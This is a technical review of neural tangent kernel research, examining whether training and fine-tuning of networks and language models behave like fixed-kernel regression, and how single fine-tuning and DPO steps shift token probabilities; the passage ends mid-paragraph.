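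They could not tell whether the advantage would vanish completely under gradient flow, because training at even lower rates, or repeating the test at many widths, took too much computation. They did reach the gradient-flow limit on an artificial task, in which the label is the product of two bits hidden among 30 noisy ones. The error stopped changing as the learning rate fell, and the network still beat both kernels. This agrees with the theory of feature learning for such products, but it doesn't show whether the advantage would also persist on images.

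Vyas and colleagues tested only two-class tasks because kernels for more classes required too much computation, and they say the result need not hold for every dataset and architecture. They also compared each network only with its own NTK, so a different kernel might do better. This possibility is consistent with Adlam and colleagues' experiments, where the exponent rose from fully connected to flattened to pooled kernels.

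### Refitting with the after-kernel

If a network beats its initial kernel because the kernel changes during training, then the kernel at the end of training should perform better than the initial one. Long (2021) named this final kernel the "after kernel" and tested it in *Properties of the After Kernel*. He took a trained network's gradients as fixed features and fitted a support vector machine to them, which separates the classes by the widest possible margin. For much of training, a support vector machine fitted in this way had a far lower test error than the network itself, so the gradients contained information that the network's output didn't yet reflect.

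Vyas and colleagues ran a similar test with their own training method. They kept the trained network's gradients but discarded its output, because a linearisation that keeps the output already has the network's accuracy. The new model therefore had to learn the labels from zero. When they trained the network on n images and refitted the after-kernel on the same images, the kernel's error was close to the network's at every n. Refitting on n new images gave nearly the same result, so the gradients hadn't simply stored the training labels.

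This makes it possible to separate the use of data to improve the kernel from its use to fit the labels. Vyas and colleagues trained networks on between 500 and about a million images, then refitted each network's after-kernel on only 500. The error kept falling as the networks were trained on more images, with no sign of a dataset size beyond which the kernel stops improving.

They also froze the after-kernels from 16,000 and 64,000 images and measured their learning curves. The exponents were 0.103 and 0.097, lower than the initial kernel's 0.185. The kernel from 64,000 images was still more accurate than the one from 16,000, so the lower exponents aren't a sign that training damaged the kernels. Both already contained information from thousands of labels, so they did well with few images and improved less as more were added. No single fixed kernel reproduced the network's learning curve,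 since each point on that curve uses a different kernel, which the network has learned from that amount of data.

*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) reports a related result for a residual network of width 128 trained on CIFAR-5m. If the kernel had stopped changing, its eigenvalues and its match with the labels would predict how fast the test loss falls. The test loss fell faster than predicted from the after-kernel (the kernel taken after training), which suggests the kernel was still improving.

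### Does the kernel settle early?

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, reached a different conclusion about the timing. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. They measured the kernel's change between two times as one minus the cosine similarity of its Gram matrices. The kernel changed rapidly in the first few epochs, then continued to change at a low, steady speed. The slowdown also appeared when the learning rate stayed constant, so it did not depend on lowering the rate during training.

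To find out when the kernel became useful, Fort and colleagues trained the full network for some number of epochs, then linearised it and trained only the linearised version. Linearising after three or four epochs instead of at the start cut the final error by at least a factor of three. Linearising after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as training the full network for all 200.

The researchers found another change at about the same time. They copied a network at different points in training, trained the two copies on different random batches, and measured the error along a straight line between their final weights. The error was high in the middle of the line if they made the copies at the very start, but not if they made them after two or three epochs. The first few epochs therefore determined which region of low loss the network would end up in.

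Fort and colleagues also compared linearised training with ordinary training at a very low learning rate, starting both from the same partly trained network. Ordinary training did better only when that network had trained for no more than a few epochs. For networks trained longer, a fixed kernel described low-rate training well, but not training at the high learning rates used in practice.

Vyas and colleagues agreed that the initial kernel is inadequate but disputed the idea of a fast phase followed by a slow one. They extracted the kernel at many points in a training run on 64,000 CIFAR-5m images and refitted each one to the full training set. For about the first 140 batches, or half an epoch, the refitted kernels' error hardly changed, and the network behaved like its linearisation. After that, the error followed a power law in training time until the network had fitted over 95% of its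 training data, after 32 epochs.

Both descriptions can fit the same curve. Suppose that the refitted error halves whenever the training time quadruples.

| Epochs of training | Error after refitting | Average fall per epoch since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | – |
| 4 | 10% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 5% | 0.42 points |
| 64 | 2.5% | 0.05 points |

This curve drops steeply and then flattens on ordinary axes, as though learning had almost finished after a few epochs, but on logarithmic axes it is a straight line, with no point where learning suddenly slows. Vyas and colleagues say that their data is compatible with Fort and colleagues' and that the choice of axes explains the different conclusions. They prefer logarithmic axes because losses often follow power laws in training time, and a power law always looks like a sudden slowdown on ordinary axes.

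Replotting the kernel's error doesn't explain the disappearing error barrier, which is a separate measurement. The two groups also defined kernel performance differently. Fort and colleagues' linearised network kept the outputs it had already learned, so its error reflected progress in fitting the labels as well as the quality of the kernel. Vyas and colleagues removed those outputs, so their test isolates the kernel's quality better. Their result is good evidence that the kernel keeps improving after the first few epochs. It matters most for large datasets, where small further improvements in the kernel add up to a better exponent.

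### Alignment with the labels

A kernel can change without becoming more useful, so researchers also measure how well it matches the labels. A common measure for a Gram matrix K and labels y is

alignment = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It reaches 1 when K is proportional to yyᵀ, so that examples with the same label are similar and examples with opposite labels are opposites. For two examples with similarity 0.9, the labels (1, 1) give an alignment of 0.999 and the labels (1, −1) give 0.05. If training changes the similarity from 0.9 to −0.9, the two values swap. High alignment means that the labels lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

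In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, the residual network's alignment rose throughout training, and the kernel's top eigenvector accounted for a growing share of the labels. These measurements used images outside the training set, so what the kernel had learned about the classes applied beyond the training images.

A two-layer linear network, f(x) = a · (Wx), shows how training can produce alignment. Its kernel is

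Θ(x, x′) = ‖a‖² x · x′ + (Wx) · (Wx′).

If the weights start very small, the output is close to zero and the training errors are close to −y. Gradient flow then increases W mainly along v = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, the input direction that predicts the labels. The second term of the kernel becomes roughly proportional to (v · x)(v · x′), so inputs count as similar if they agree along v. If the weights grow from about 0.01 to 0.1, the random initial values contribute only about 1% of the kernel, but the output is still only about 0.01 because it multiplies two small weights. The kernel therefore changes shape before the loss visibly falls. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan named this the silent alignment effect in 2021.

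Whether the kernel improves before the error falls depends on the scale of the initial weights. Vyas and colleagues used the larger initial weights of the NTK parameterisation. In their run, the network's error fell for half an epoch while the kernel stayed nearly constant, and the kernel began to improve only after that. Silent alignment therefore does not occur in every run where the kernel improves.

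In more recent work, Kharel and colleagues compared gradients on the same examples before and after training, using artificial data and standard regression datasets. After training, the gradients at different inputs clustered more tightly, so fewer distinct directions described them. This lowers the effective dimension in their generalisation bound, a reduction that a calculation from the initial gradients would not show.

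## Does fine-tuning a pretrained language model behave like kernel regression?

Vyas and colleagues' after-kernels predicted well from few labels because earlier training had improved them. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a new task, so it starts from a kernel of this kind. If that kernel then stayed fixed, we could use kernel regression to predict the course and result of fine-tuning.

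Jacot and colleagues' 2018 theorem doesn't show that the neural tangent kernel stays fixed during fine-tuning. The theorem assumes random initial weights, unlimited width and plain gradient descent, but fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights in a model of finite width and usually uses Adam.

A pretrained model may still keep its kernel nearly fixed, because it may have little left to learn. In Chizat and colleagues' estimate for lazy training, the relative change in the gradients is proportional to the error that training has to correct. Suppose pretraining leaves the two-weight model y = w₁w₂x with both weights equal to 1, so that at x = 1 its output is 1 and its kernel is 2. Fine-tuning it to output 1.1 increases the kernel by 10%, while fine-tuning it to output 4 doubles the weights and quadruples the kernel.

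*More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) used the gradients of pretrained vision models as fixed features for kernel regression on new image tasks. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) reports that this came within 6 percentage points of the accuracy of fine-tuning on several tasks. So these gradients are good features. But a network could reach a similar accuracy while its kernel changes, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning relies on the pretrained gradients.

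### Two conditions and a kernel for Adam

To study the training process itself, Malladi and colleagues define kernel behaviour by two conditions:

- Linearisation: at each step, the change in the output is close to the inner product of the output's gradient and the change in the weights.
- Fixed features: the gradient stays close to its value before fine-tuning.

Both conditions are necessary. Any network satisfies the linearisation condition if the steps are small enough, but its gradients can still change a lot over many steps.

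Adam needs a different kernel. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Early in training, with a small learning rate, the gradient changes little between steps, so this ratio is close to +1 or −1. Adam then behaves like sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount η in the direction that lowers the loss. For a training example x′ with loss derivative g, one step changes the output at x by

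−η sign(g) × [∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′))].

The expression in square brackets replaces the NTK. It isn't symmetric, so it isn't a kernel in the usual sense. Suppose the gradient is (3, 0.1) at x and (1, −1) at x′. The ordinary NTK between them is 2.9 in both directions. Under sign descent, training on x′ changes the output at x in proportion to 3 − 0.1 = 2.9, but training on x changes the output at x′ in proportion to 1 − 1 = 0.

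Malladi and colleagues checked that sign descent is a reasonable substitute for Adam. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative, sign descent reached 87.6% accuracy with 16 training examples per label, compared with 88.3% for Adam. The substitution holds only early in training. *Tensor Programs IVb* found that Adam's general fixed-feature limit is non-linear, so no ordinary kernel describes it.

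### When the new task looks like pretraining

The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter language model pretrained to fill in blanks in text. Prompt-based fine-tuning puts the new task in the same form. For a film review, the prompt adds "It was" and a blank, and the model predicts by comparing its scores for "great" and "terrible". Standard fine-tuning discards these word scores and attaches a new output layer.

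Malladi and colleagues call a task natural if, before any fine-tuning, the loss derivative g goes to zero on every example as the pretrained model gets wider. They proved that prompt-based fine-tuning on a natural task satisfies both conditions in the infinite-width limit. The theorem covers transformers and holds for both SGD and sign descent.

The two-weight model shows why a small derivative helps. At x = 1, one step of gradient descent changes its output f by exactly

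−ηgΘ + η²g²f.

The first term is the kernel's prediction, and the second is the deviation from it. Dividing g by 10 divides the first term by 10 and the second by 100. A three-layer linear network has the same kind of second term.

The general proof uses Yang and Hu's classification, in which the hidden activations change by order m^(−r) and any r above zero gives a fixed kernel. If g shrinks as m^(−c) for some positive c, this has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by m^(−c), which raises r by c. A model can therefore learn features during pretraining, with r = 0, but not during fine-tuning, where r = c. Under sign descent the step size doesn't depend on g, so for that case the theorem also assumes that the learning rate falls in proportion to g. The theorem doesn't apply when the output layer is new and untrained, because the initial errors then don't shrink with width.

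The assumption is strong, because it means a wide enough model solves the task before fine-tuning begins. Malladi and colleagues compared RoBERTa-base (width 768) with RoBERTa-large (width 1,024). Across nine tasks, the average size of the derivative was about 0.41 for both models. It fell clearly on one task, from 0.32 to 0.25, and rose on three. This is a weak test, since the larger model is also deeper and only a third wider, but it gives the assumption little support.

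### RoBERTa on 14 tasks

The 14 tasks include judging sentiment, classifying news by topic, deciding whether one sentence follows from another and recognising paraphrases. For most tests, Malladi and colleagues used 16 or 64 training examples per label and repeated each test on five random subsets. They added the kernel's prediction to the pretrained model's own output. That output contains what the model learned about the task during pretraining, whereas in the theory for random starts the initial output is unwanted noise.

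They set three thresholds by hand:

| Test | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The kernel solves the task | At least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance |
| Linearisation | The linearised network, given the fine-tuned weights, shows at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning |
| Fixed features | Kernel entries change by less than twice their original size, on average |

By the paper's count, the kernel solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and eight of the tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour. The next table gives accuracies for prompt-based fine-tuning with SGD and for the corresponding kernel, including a test with 512 examples per label.

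| Task | 16: fine-tuned | 16: kernel | 64: fine-tuned | 64: kernel | 512: fine-tuned | 512: kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 89.0% | 88.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 88.5% | 88.6% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 95.4% | 93.5% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 59.2% | 53.0% | 68.7% | 60.4% | 78.4% | 67.4% |
| TREC (type of question) | 80.3% | 56.0% | 93.2% | 77.8% | 97.2% | 88.2% |

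On SST-2, the kernel and the linearised network both do almost as well as fine-tuning. With Adam and 64 examples per label, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 79.0% to 89.3%, and the linearised network reached 88.6%.

The thresholds are lenient, however. The one for fixed features would allow every entry of the kernel to nearly triple or to become nearly its own negative. On SST-2 with 64 examples per label, the entries changed by 66% of their size on average, so it is hard to call them fixed. On MR, another set of film reviews, they changed by only 14% with 16 examples per label and 37% with 64. The count of 12 solved tasks also looks generous. TREC, MNLI and SNLI (another entailment task) all miss the 90% mark when judged by average accuracy under SGD, with both 16 and 64 examples per label. Malladi and colleagues advise readers to look at the underlying numbers.

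In those results, the kernel also seems to fall further behind as the data grows. Excluding TREC, the average gap between fine-tuning and the kernel is 2.3 points with 16 examples per label, 3.2 with 64 and 4.1 with 512. On TREC, the gap narrows from 24 points to 9. Vyas and colleagues also found that the gap widens with more data for networks trained from scratch. Even 512 examples per label is a small dataset for fine-tuning, so the best agreement comes from the setting where a network has the least data from which to improve its kernel.

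### What does a prompt change?

The kernel depends on a good prompt much more than fine-tuning does. These are the results for SST-2 with 16 examples per label:

| Set-up | Fine-tuned | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| "It was" and a blank | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| A blank with no other words | 88.1% | 78.3% |
| No prompt, new output layer | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Removing the words "It was" from the prompt hardly affects fine-tuning but lowers the kernel's accuracy by 10 points. A likely reason is that fine-tuning can make up for a poor prompt by changing the model's features, which a fixed kernel can't do.

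Malladi and colleagues explain the failure on TREC in the same way. Its prompt is only a blank and a colon before the question, and the model has to fill the blank with a word such as "Human" or "Location". The prompt doesn't indicate that the word should name a type of question, and the model's accuracy before fine-tuning was 27.4%. With 512 examples per label, adding the prompt lowered the kernel's accuracy from 93.3% to 88.2%.

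How close the pretrained model is to a solution doesn't explain every result. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 48% on MNLI and 50% on SNLI, well above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, yet the kernel did poorly on both. With 16 examples per label, the linearised network's accuracy on MNLI was 43.6%, lower than the model's before fine-tuning. On RTE, a two-label entailment task, the model started at 53%, close to chance, but the kernel matched fine-tuning with 16 examples per label. Malladi and colleagues don't explain these exceptions.

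The learning rate also matters. On AG News, a news-topic task, the kernel nearly matched the accuracy of fine-tuning with Adam, but the fine-tuning failed the linearisation test. Malladi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with a very small learning rate could have solved the task within the kernel regime, while the rate that gave the best accuracy was larger and took the model out of that regime.

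### Vision-language models leave the linear regime

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, applied the same linearisation test to CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They fine-tuned CLIP models on eight image-classification tasks, then put the fine-tuned weights into the linearisation around the pretrained model. The linearised version was much less accurate than the fine-tuned model, so ordinary fine-tuning had left the linear regime.

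This is important evidence against a general rule, because CLIP's set-up should favour the kernel. CLIP computes class scores from text descriptions, as in pretraining, so the new task already has a meaningful prompt. But some of the tasks have tens of thousands of training images, far more than in Malladi and colleagues' few-shot tests, and a model can improve its kernel more with that much data.

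Training the linearised model directly worked better than linearising after ordinary fine-tuning, though ordinary fine-tuning still gave higher accuracy on single tasks. Linearised training did better at task arithmetic, which adds the weight changes from several tasks to get one model that can do them all. These results show that deliberately fine-tuning a model in the kernel regime is possible and may be useful, but not that ordinary fine-tuning happens in that regime.

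### LoRA as a random projection

If fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime, the kernel could explain why LoRA (low-rank adaptation) works. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and adds a product BA of two thin matrices, whose shared inner dimension k is the rank. Malladi and colleagues analyse a version in which B starts random and A starts at zero, so the model's output is initially unchanged.

Let M be the gradient of the output with respect to W at one input, and M′ the gradient at another. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to A is BᵀM, and the gradient with respect to B is zero because A is zero. LoRA's kernel therefore replaces the inner product of M and M′ in the full fine-tuning kernel with the inner product of BᵀM and BᵀM′. Multiplying by Bᵀ is a random projection to k dimensions. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such projections approximately preserve the inner products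 between n vectors if k is of order log(n)/ε², where ε is the allowed error relative to the vectors' lengths. LoRA then has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning, and so nearly the same training dynamics.

At the ranks used in practice, the approximation is rough. With suitably scaled random entries, the error in one layer can be about 1/√k of the product of the two gradients' lengths, or 35% at rank 8. Errors in different layers partly cancel, and in Malladi and colleagues' tests at rank 8, LoRA and full fine-tuning performed similarly on several tasks. The argument also applies only at the start of training, because once A is no longer zero, B has a gradient too, which adds a new term to the kernel. If full fine-tuning leaves the kernel regime, the theorem does not explain why LoRA works.

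Similar kernels don't guarantee that gradient descent on A and B finds a good solution. A linearised network's squared loss is convex in the change to W, but LoRA writes this change as a product of A and B. Squared loss is generally not convex in the factors of a product, even for a model as simple as y = w₁w₂x. *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime Has No Spurious Local Minima* (Jang, Lee and Ryu, 2024) shows that, for n examples with one output each, every local minimum is also a global one once the rank reaches about √(2n). This is rank 8 for 32 examples and about 141 for 10,000. The result assumes that the linearisation describes fine-tuning, which is disputed.

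### Forcing the weights to stay close

We can keep fine-tuning near the pretrained model by penalising distance from the pretrained weights. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add ½ρ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ₀ contains the pretrained weights and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. They apply the penalty only when it doesn't conflict with reducing the training loss.

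Let R be the initial error, G a bound on the size of the gradients and H a bound on how fast they change with the weights. For a constant penalty, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove that the weights never move further than 2GR/ρ. They also prove that at time t the outputs of the network and its linearisation differ by at most

2G²R (4HR/ρ + 1) × [t − (1 − e^(−ρt))/ρ].

This bound keeps growing with time, so it can't show that the two models converge to the same solution. It also stays positive when H = 0, even though the network then equals its linearisation, because the proof compares a network trained with the penalty to a linearised network trained without it. When H = 0, the penalty causes all of the difference between the two runs, and a stronger penalty makes the bound larger. Penalising both models would give a fairer comparison.

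The method was tested by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base with LoRA on SST-2 and on CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical. The gap in the table is the measured distance between the network's outputs and those of its linearisation.

| Penalty ρ | CoLA: weight change | CoLA: gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: weight change | SST-2: gap | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
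| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 80.4% | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A stronger penalty always keeps the weights closer to the pretrained ones, but it doesn't reliably bring the network closer to its linearisation. On SST-2, a penalty of 1 cuts the weight change by almost 80%, yet the gap between the network and its linearisation is larger than with no penalty. The strongest penalty produces the smallest gap on both tasks, but it lowers accuracy by 5 points on CoLA and 2 on SST-2. Moderate penalties don't reduce accuracy, which may make the method useful for other reasons. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that their analysis covers only fine-tuning with the penalty, so despite the title it doesn't explain ordinary fine-tuning.

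### Does the kernel's condition number predict performance?

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also claim that the kernel can predict how well fine-tuning will work before it starts. Their measure is the condition number

(λ_max + σ)/(λ_min + σ),

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Gram matrix on 32 training examples, and σ is a ridge term fixed at 0.0001. They report that a lower condition number goes with lower loss and higher accuracy.

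The theorem behind the claim is about training error, and says nothing about new data. For labels y, it places the training error between

(σ‖y‖/(σ + λ_max))² and (σ‖y‖/(σ + λ_min))².

In the experiments, λ_min was almost always close to zero, so the upper limit on the error was about ‖y‖², the error of a model that always predicts 0. The condition number is then roughly λ_max/σ, so it mostly measures the size of the kernel. A larger λ_max raises the condition number but reduces the lower limit on the error, whereas we would expect the error to rise if a high condition number meant poor training.

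The main use they propose is choosing which layers to fine-tune. They tried four choices of LoRA weights on each of four datasets, including Yelp and IMDb reviews.

| Dataset | Condition number, lowest to highest | Accuracy, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 2,320 to 11,618 | 73.2% to 73.4% |
| SST-2 | 451 to 6,792 | 82.7% to 83.6% |
| Yelp | 39 to 4,167 | 88.2% to 88.2% |
| IMDb | 10 to 5,899 | 89.5% to 89.6% |

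On both Yelp and IMDb, the condition number varies more than 100-fold while accuracy changes by at most 0.1 points. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should fix the choice of weights and vary the dataset. The correlation is then strong, and for three of the four choices, ordering the datasets by condition number also orders them by accuracy. But there are only four datasets, and they differ in length, subject and difficulty as well as in their kernels. With another model, OPT-125M, IMDb had the lowest condition number (210) but an accuracy of 70.0%, while Yelp had an accuracy of 82.1% with a condition number of 310. The measure may help to spot hard tasks, but these results don't support using it to choose layers.

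### Cosine similarity in larger models

The language models in the tests described so far had roughly 125 million parameters. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, measured the kernels of two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. As they fine-tuned each model with LoRA to classify the sentiment of financial text, the cosine similarity between its current and initial kernels stayed above 0.99.

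Because cosine similarity ignores a kernel's overall size, the entries of RoBERTa's kernel could change a lot while the similarity stays near 1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the kernel's size changes and account for this by rescaling time, since doubling the kernel makes training follow the same path twice as fast. They prove that if the similarity stays above 1 − ε, the remaining error in the kernel is at most √(2ε)/(1 − ε) of its norm. Even a similarity of 0.99 therefore allows an error of up to 14%.

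An error of 14% can also be concentrated in the part of the kernel that matters most. For example, a Gram matrix for 100 examples might have one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 eigenvalues of 1. If training reduced all the small eigenvalues to 0.01, the similarity with the initial matrix would still be 0.995, even though the model would learn 99 of the 100 patterns a hundred times more slowly. Real kernels often have one dominant eigenvalue. In Jacot and colleagues' experiment on MNIST, its eigenvector was almost constant, so it contained little information for telling the digits apart. A stricter test would remove this nearly constant pattern before computing the similarity, or compare the kernels only along the patterns in the labels.

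As further evidence, Wang and colleagues report that kernel regression reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy in three areas, using Llama3-8B-Instruct and 1,000 training examples per task. The first column of figures below, calculated from their main results, gives the model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

| Area | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|---|
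| Financial | 72.5% | 77.3% | 71.6% |
| Legal | 58.9% | 52.4% | 54.5% |
| Psychological | 78.8% | 85.1% | 88.4% |

The original model would pass the 90% test in all three areas without any fine-tuning. On the financial tasks, kernel regression did slightly worse than the original model, and on the legal tasks, fine-tuning made the model worse. These results are therefore very weak evidence about whether a fixed kernel describes fine-tuning.

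NTK-Selector, the paper's method for choosing extra training data, scores each general-purpose example by its average kernel value with 1,000 examples from the target area, then adds the 9,000 highest-scoring ones to the training set. Over eight tasks, this raised Llama's average accuracy from 68.7% with the 1,000 examples alone to 76.6%. Adding 9,000 random examples gave 74.3%, so most of the gain came from having more data, but NTK-Selector also beat the five other selection methods tested. For Qwen, random examples lowered the average from 74.4% to 72.9%, while NTK-Selector raised it to 78.6%. The initial kernel could rank examples well even if it changed a lot during fine-tuning, so these gains don't show that fine-tuning behaves like kernel regression.

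NTK-Selector computes its scores from an approximation to the kernel. A language model has one output for every entry in its vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama 3. The exact kernel takes the inner product of two examples' gradients for each output separately, then adds up the results. NTK-Selector uses the gradient of the sum of all the outputs, which adds cross terms, the inner products between gradients for different outputs. Wang and colleagues found that these gradients had similarities below 0.02, but there are about 128,000 cross terms for every term in the exact kernel. If the similarities were consistently 0.001, the cross terms would add up to more than 100 times the exact kernel. Wang and colleagues' proof avoids this by assuming that the output weights are independent with mean zero, so that the cross terms mostly cancel.

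### Long answers and long runs

None of these experiments tests whether a fixed kernel can predict a long piece of generated text. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models to write out their reasoning before answering, but found this too complicated for kernel regression, so they turned each task into a choice between labels. A 1,000-word answer involves at least 1,000 predictions, each with a score for every entry in the vocabulary. Each word the model generates also becomes part of its input, so a small error in the kernel's predicted scores can change one word and therefore the input for every later prediction.

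The runs were also short. Malladi and colleagues trained for about 1,000 steps on a two-label task with 16 examples per label, and NTK-Selector's models were trained for three passes over 10,000 examples. Companies fine-tune current models on far more data, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own answers, so the training data changes as the model does. Longer training gives the weights more time to move, and the RoBERTa results with 512 examples per label and the CLIP experiments suggest that more data makes a fixed kernel less accurate. Analyses that let the kernel change can still describe individual steps of such runs.

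## What does a changing kernel explain about language model training?

The kernel's equation for a single small training step holds even if the kernel changes during training, so we can use it to study individual steps of language model training without assuming that the whole run behaves like kernel regression. Unlike the convergence theorems, this gives no guarantee about where training ends.

### One step as a product of three terms

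A language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into a list of probabilities π. Suppose one step of gradient descent with learning rate η trains the model to predict token y after an input x′. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, show that the log-probabilities at any input x then change by

Δ log π(x) = −η A(x) Θ(x, x′) G(x′), plus an error of order η².

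- G(x′) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. For the cross-entropy loss it equals π(x′) − e_y, where e_y has a 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token.
- Θ(x, x′) is the empirical NTK of the logits. It is now a table with one entry for each pair of tokens: the inner product of one logit's gradient at x and another logit's gradient at x′.
- A(x) = I − 1πᵀ subtracts the average change in the logits, weighted by π(x), from each logit's change. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences from this average matter.

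Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. We train on "maybe" and measure the change at the same input, with Θ equal to the identity matrix. Then G = (0.6, 0.3, −0.9), and the logits change by η times (−0.6, −0.3, 0.9). The average of these changes, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, is η times −0.36. Subtracting it gives log-probability changes of η times (−0.24, 0.06, 1.26). The probability of "no" rises slightly although its logit falls, because the logit of "yes" falls further. At another input with the same probabilities but a kernel half as large, every change would be half as large.

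The formula holds at any stage of training, as long as the step is small. But applying it to the next step requires the new kernel, and the formula doesn't describe how the kernel changes.

When an answer has many tokens, fine-tuning supplies the correct earlier tokens at each position. The formula therefore applies at every position, and we add up the effects of all the tokens in the training answer. The kernel then compares whole strings of prompt and answer, and can describe how learning one answer changes the probability of a different answer to the same prompt. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies why models refuse harmless requests, follows only the first token of each answer to avoid this complexity, and approximates the kernel to save memory.

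### A weaker stability assumption

To explain many training steps together, Ren and Sutherland assume that a training example's relative influence on other inputs stays roughly stable. The kernel can grow or shrink, as long as the inputs it links most strongly stay mostly the same.

They tested this directly on MNIST by computing the kernel of a small convolutional network for 200 images throughout training. The kernel's size changed a lot, but the ranking of which digits most influenced which others was fairly stable after about the first 50 of 1,000 epochs. For example, training on 4s strongly affected predictions for 9s.

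The full kernel of a language model required too much computation, so Ren and Sutherland calculated a lower bound on η²‖Θ‖² by dividing the squared size of the change in log-probabilities by the squared sizes of A and G. This bound was relatively stable during fine-tuning. But a lower bound can stay steady while the kernel changes, and they computed this one from the same log-probability changes that the kernel is meant to explain. They therefore mostly assume that the kernel is stable in language models.

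### Learning one answer changes others

Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts from each of two preference datasets, one based on human feedback and the other on AI feedback. Each prompt comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Ren and Sutherland tracked the log-probabilities of both answers for 500 of the prompts, along with those of other responses the models never trained on, such as paraphrases, answers to different questions and shuffled words.

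During training on the preferred answers, the probability of those answers rose throughout. The probability of paraphrases and rejected answers typically rose at first and then fell. The decomposition suggests that this happens because similar text shares some of the upward push, but G shrinks as the model learns the training answer, while any probability that answer gains must come from other text. Shuffled words get almost no upward push, and their probability fell from the start.

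The models also became more likely to answer one training question with the preferred answer to another. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain some hallucinations, in which a fine-tuned model uses facts or phrases from an unrelated answer. They measured a rise in the log-probability of these wrong answers, but not how often a model would produce one.

### The squeezing effect

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one, relative to a reference copy of the model. The push on each answer is β(1 − a) times the usual G, with the sign reversed for the rejected answer. Here β is a constant, and a approaches 1 as the model separates the pair more clearly than the reference does, so the push fades.

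Researchers had noticed that long DPO training often lowers the probability of both answers. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to the effect of pushing down the probability of a token that is already unlikely. The table continues the three-token example and gives the change in each log-probability, divided by η.

| Update | "yes" (0.6) | "no" (0.3) | "maybe" (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower "maybe" | +0.24 | −0.06 | −1.26 |
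| Lower "yes" | −0.26 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Raise "no" and lower "maybe" | −0.20 | +0.80 | −1.20 |

Lowering "maybe" also lowers "no", and all the lost probability goes to "yes", the model's top choice. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Lowering "yes" instead raises both alternatives. In this setting, lowering token y raises another token i only if

πᵢ + π_y > Σⱼ πⱼ².

The right-hand side is large when the model is confident, and the left-hand side is small when the rejected token is unlikely. Both conditions are common when a fine-tuned model trains on rejected answers written by people or other models. If the model generates its own rejected answers, they are more likely to contain probable tokens, which should weaken the effect.

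Ren and Sutherland proved part of this for a model that trains only its output layer, where Θ at a single input is a multiple of the identity. For any step size, the rejected token loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens gains it. The proof leaves out the upward push on the preferred answer, which can change the result. In the last row of the table, both answers have the same preceding text, so the probabilities in the two pushes cancel and "yes" loses probability. This kind of squeezing therefore requires the preceding text to differ, as it does after the first token where the two answers diverge. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation but leave the interaction between the two pushes to later work.

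In their DPO experiments, the preferred answer's probability typically rose briefly and then fell, though more slowly than the rejected answer's. To find out where the probability went, they recorded the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. This fits the squeezing effect, but any training that makes a model more confident would raise the same total. Longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO, which concentrates the model's predictions, made the probabilities of other answers fall faster, and this is more specific evidence for the effect.

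The proposed remedy is to fine-tune on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer unlikely. The test used a Qwen1.5 model with 1.8 billion parameters, and two language models judged its answers to about 1,000 test questions against those of a model trained the usual way.

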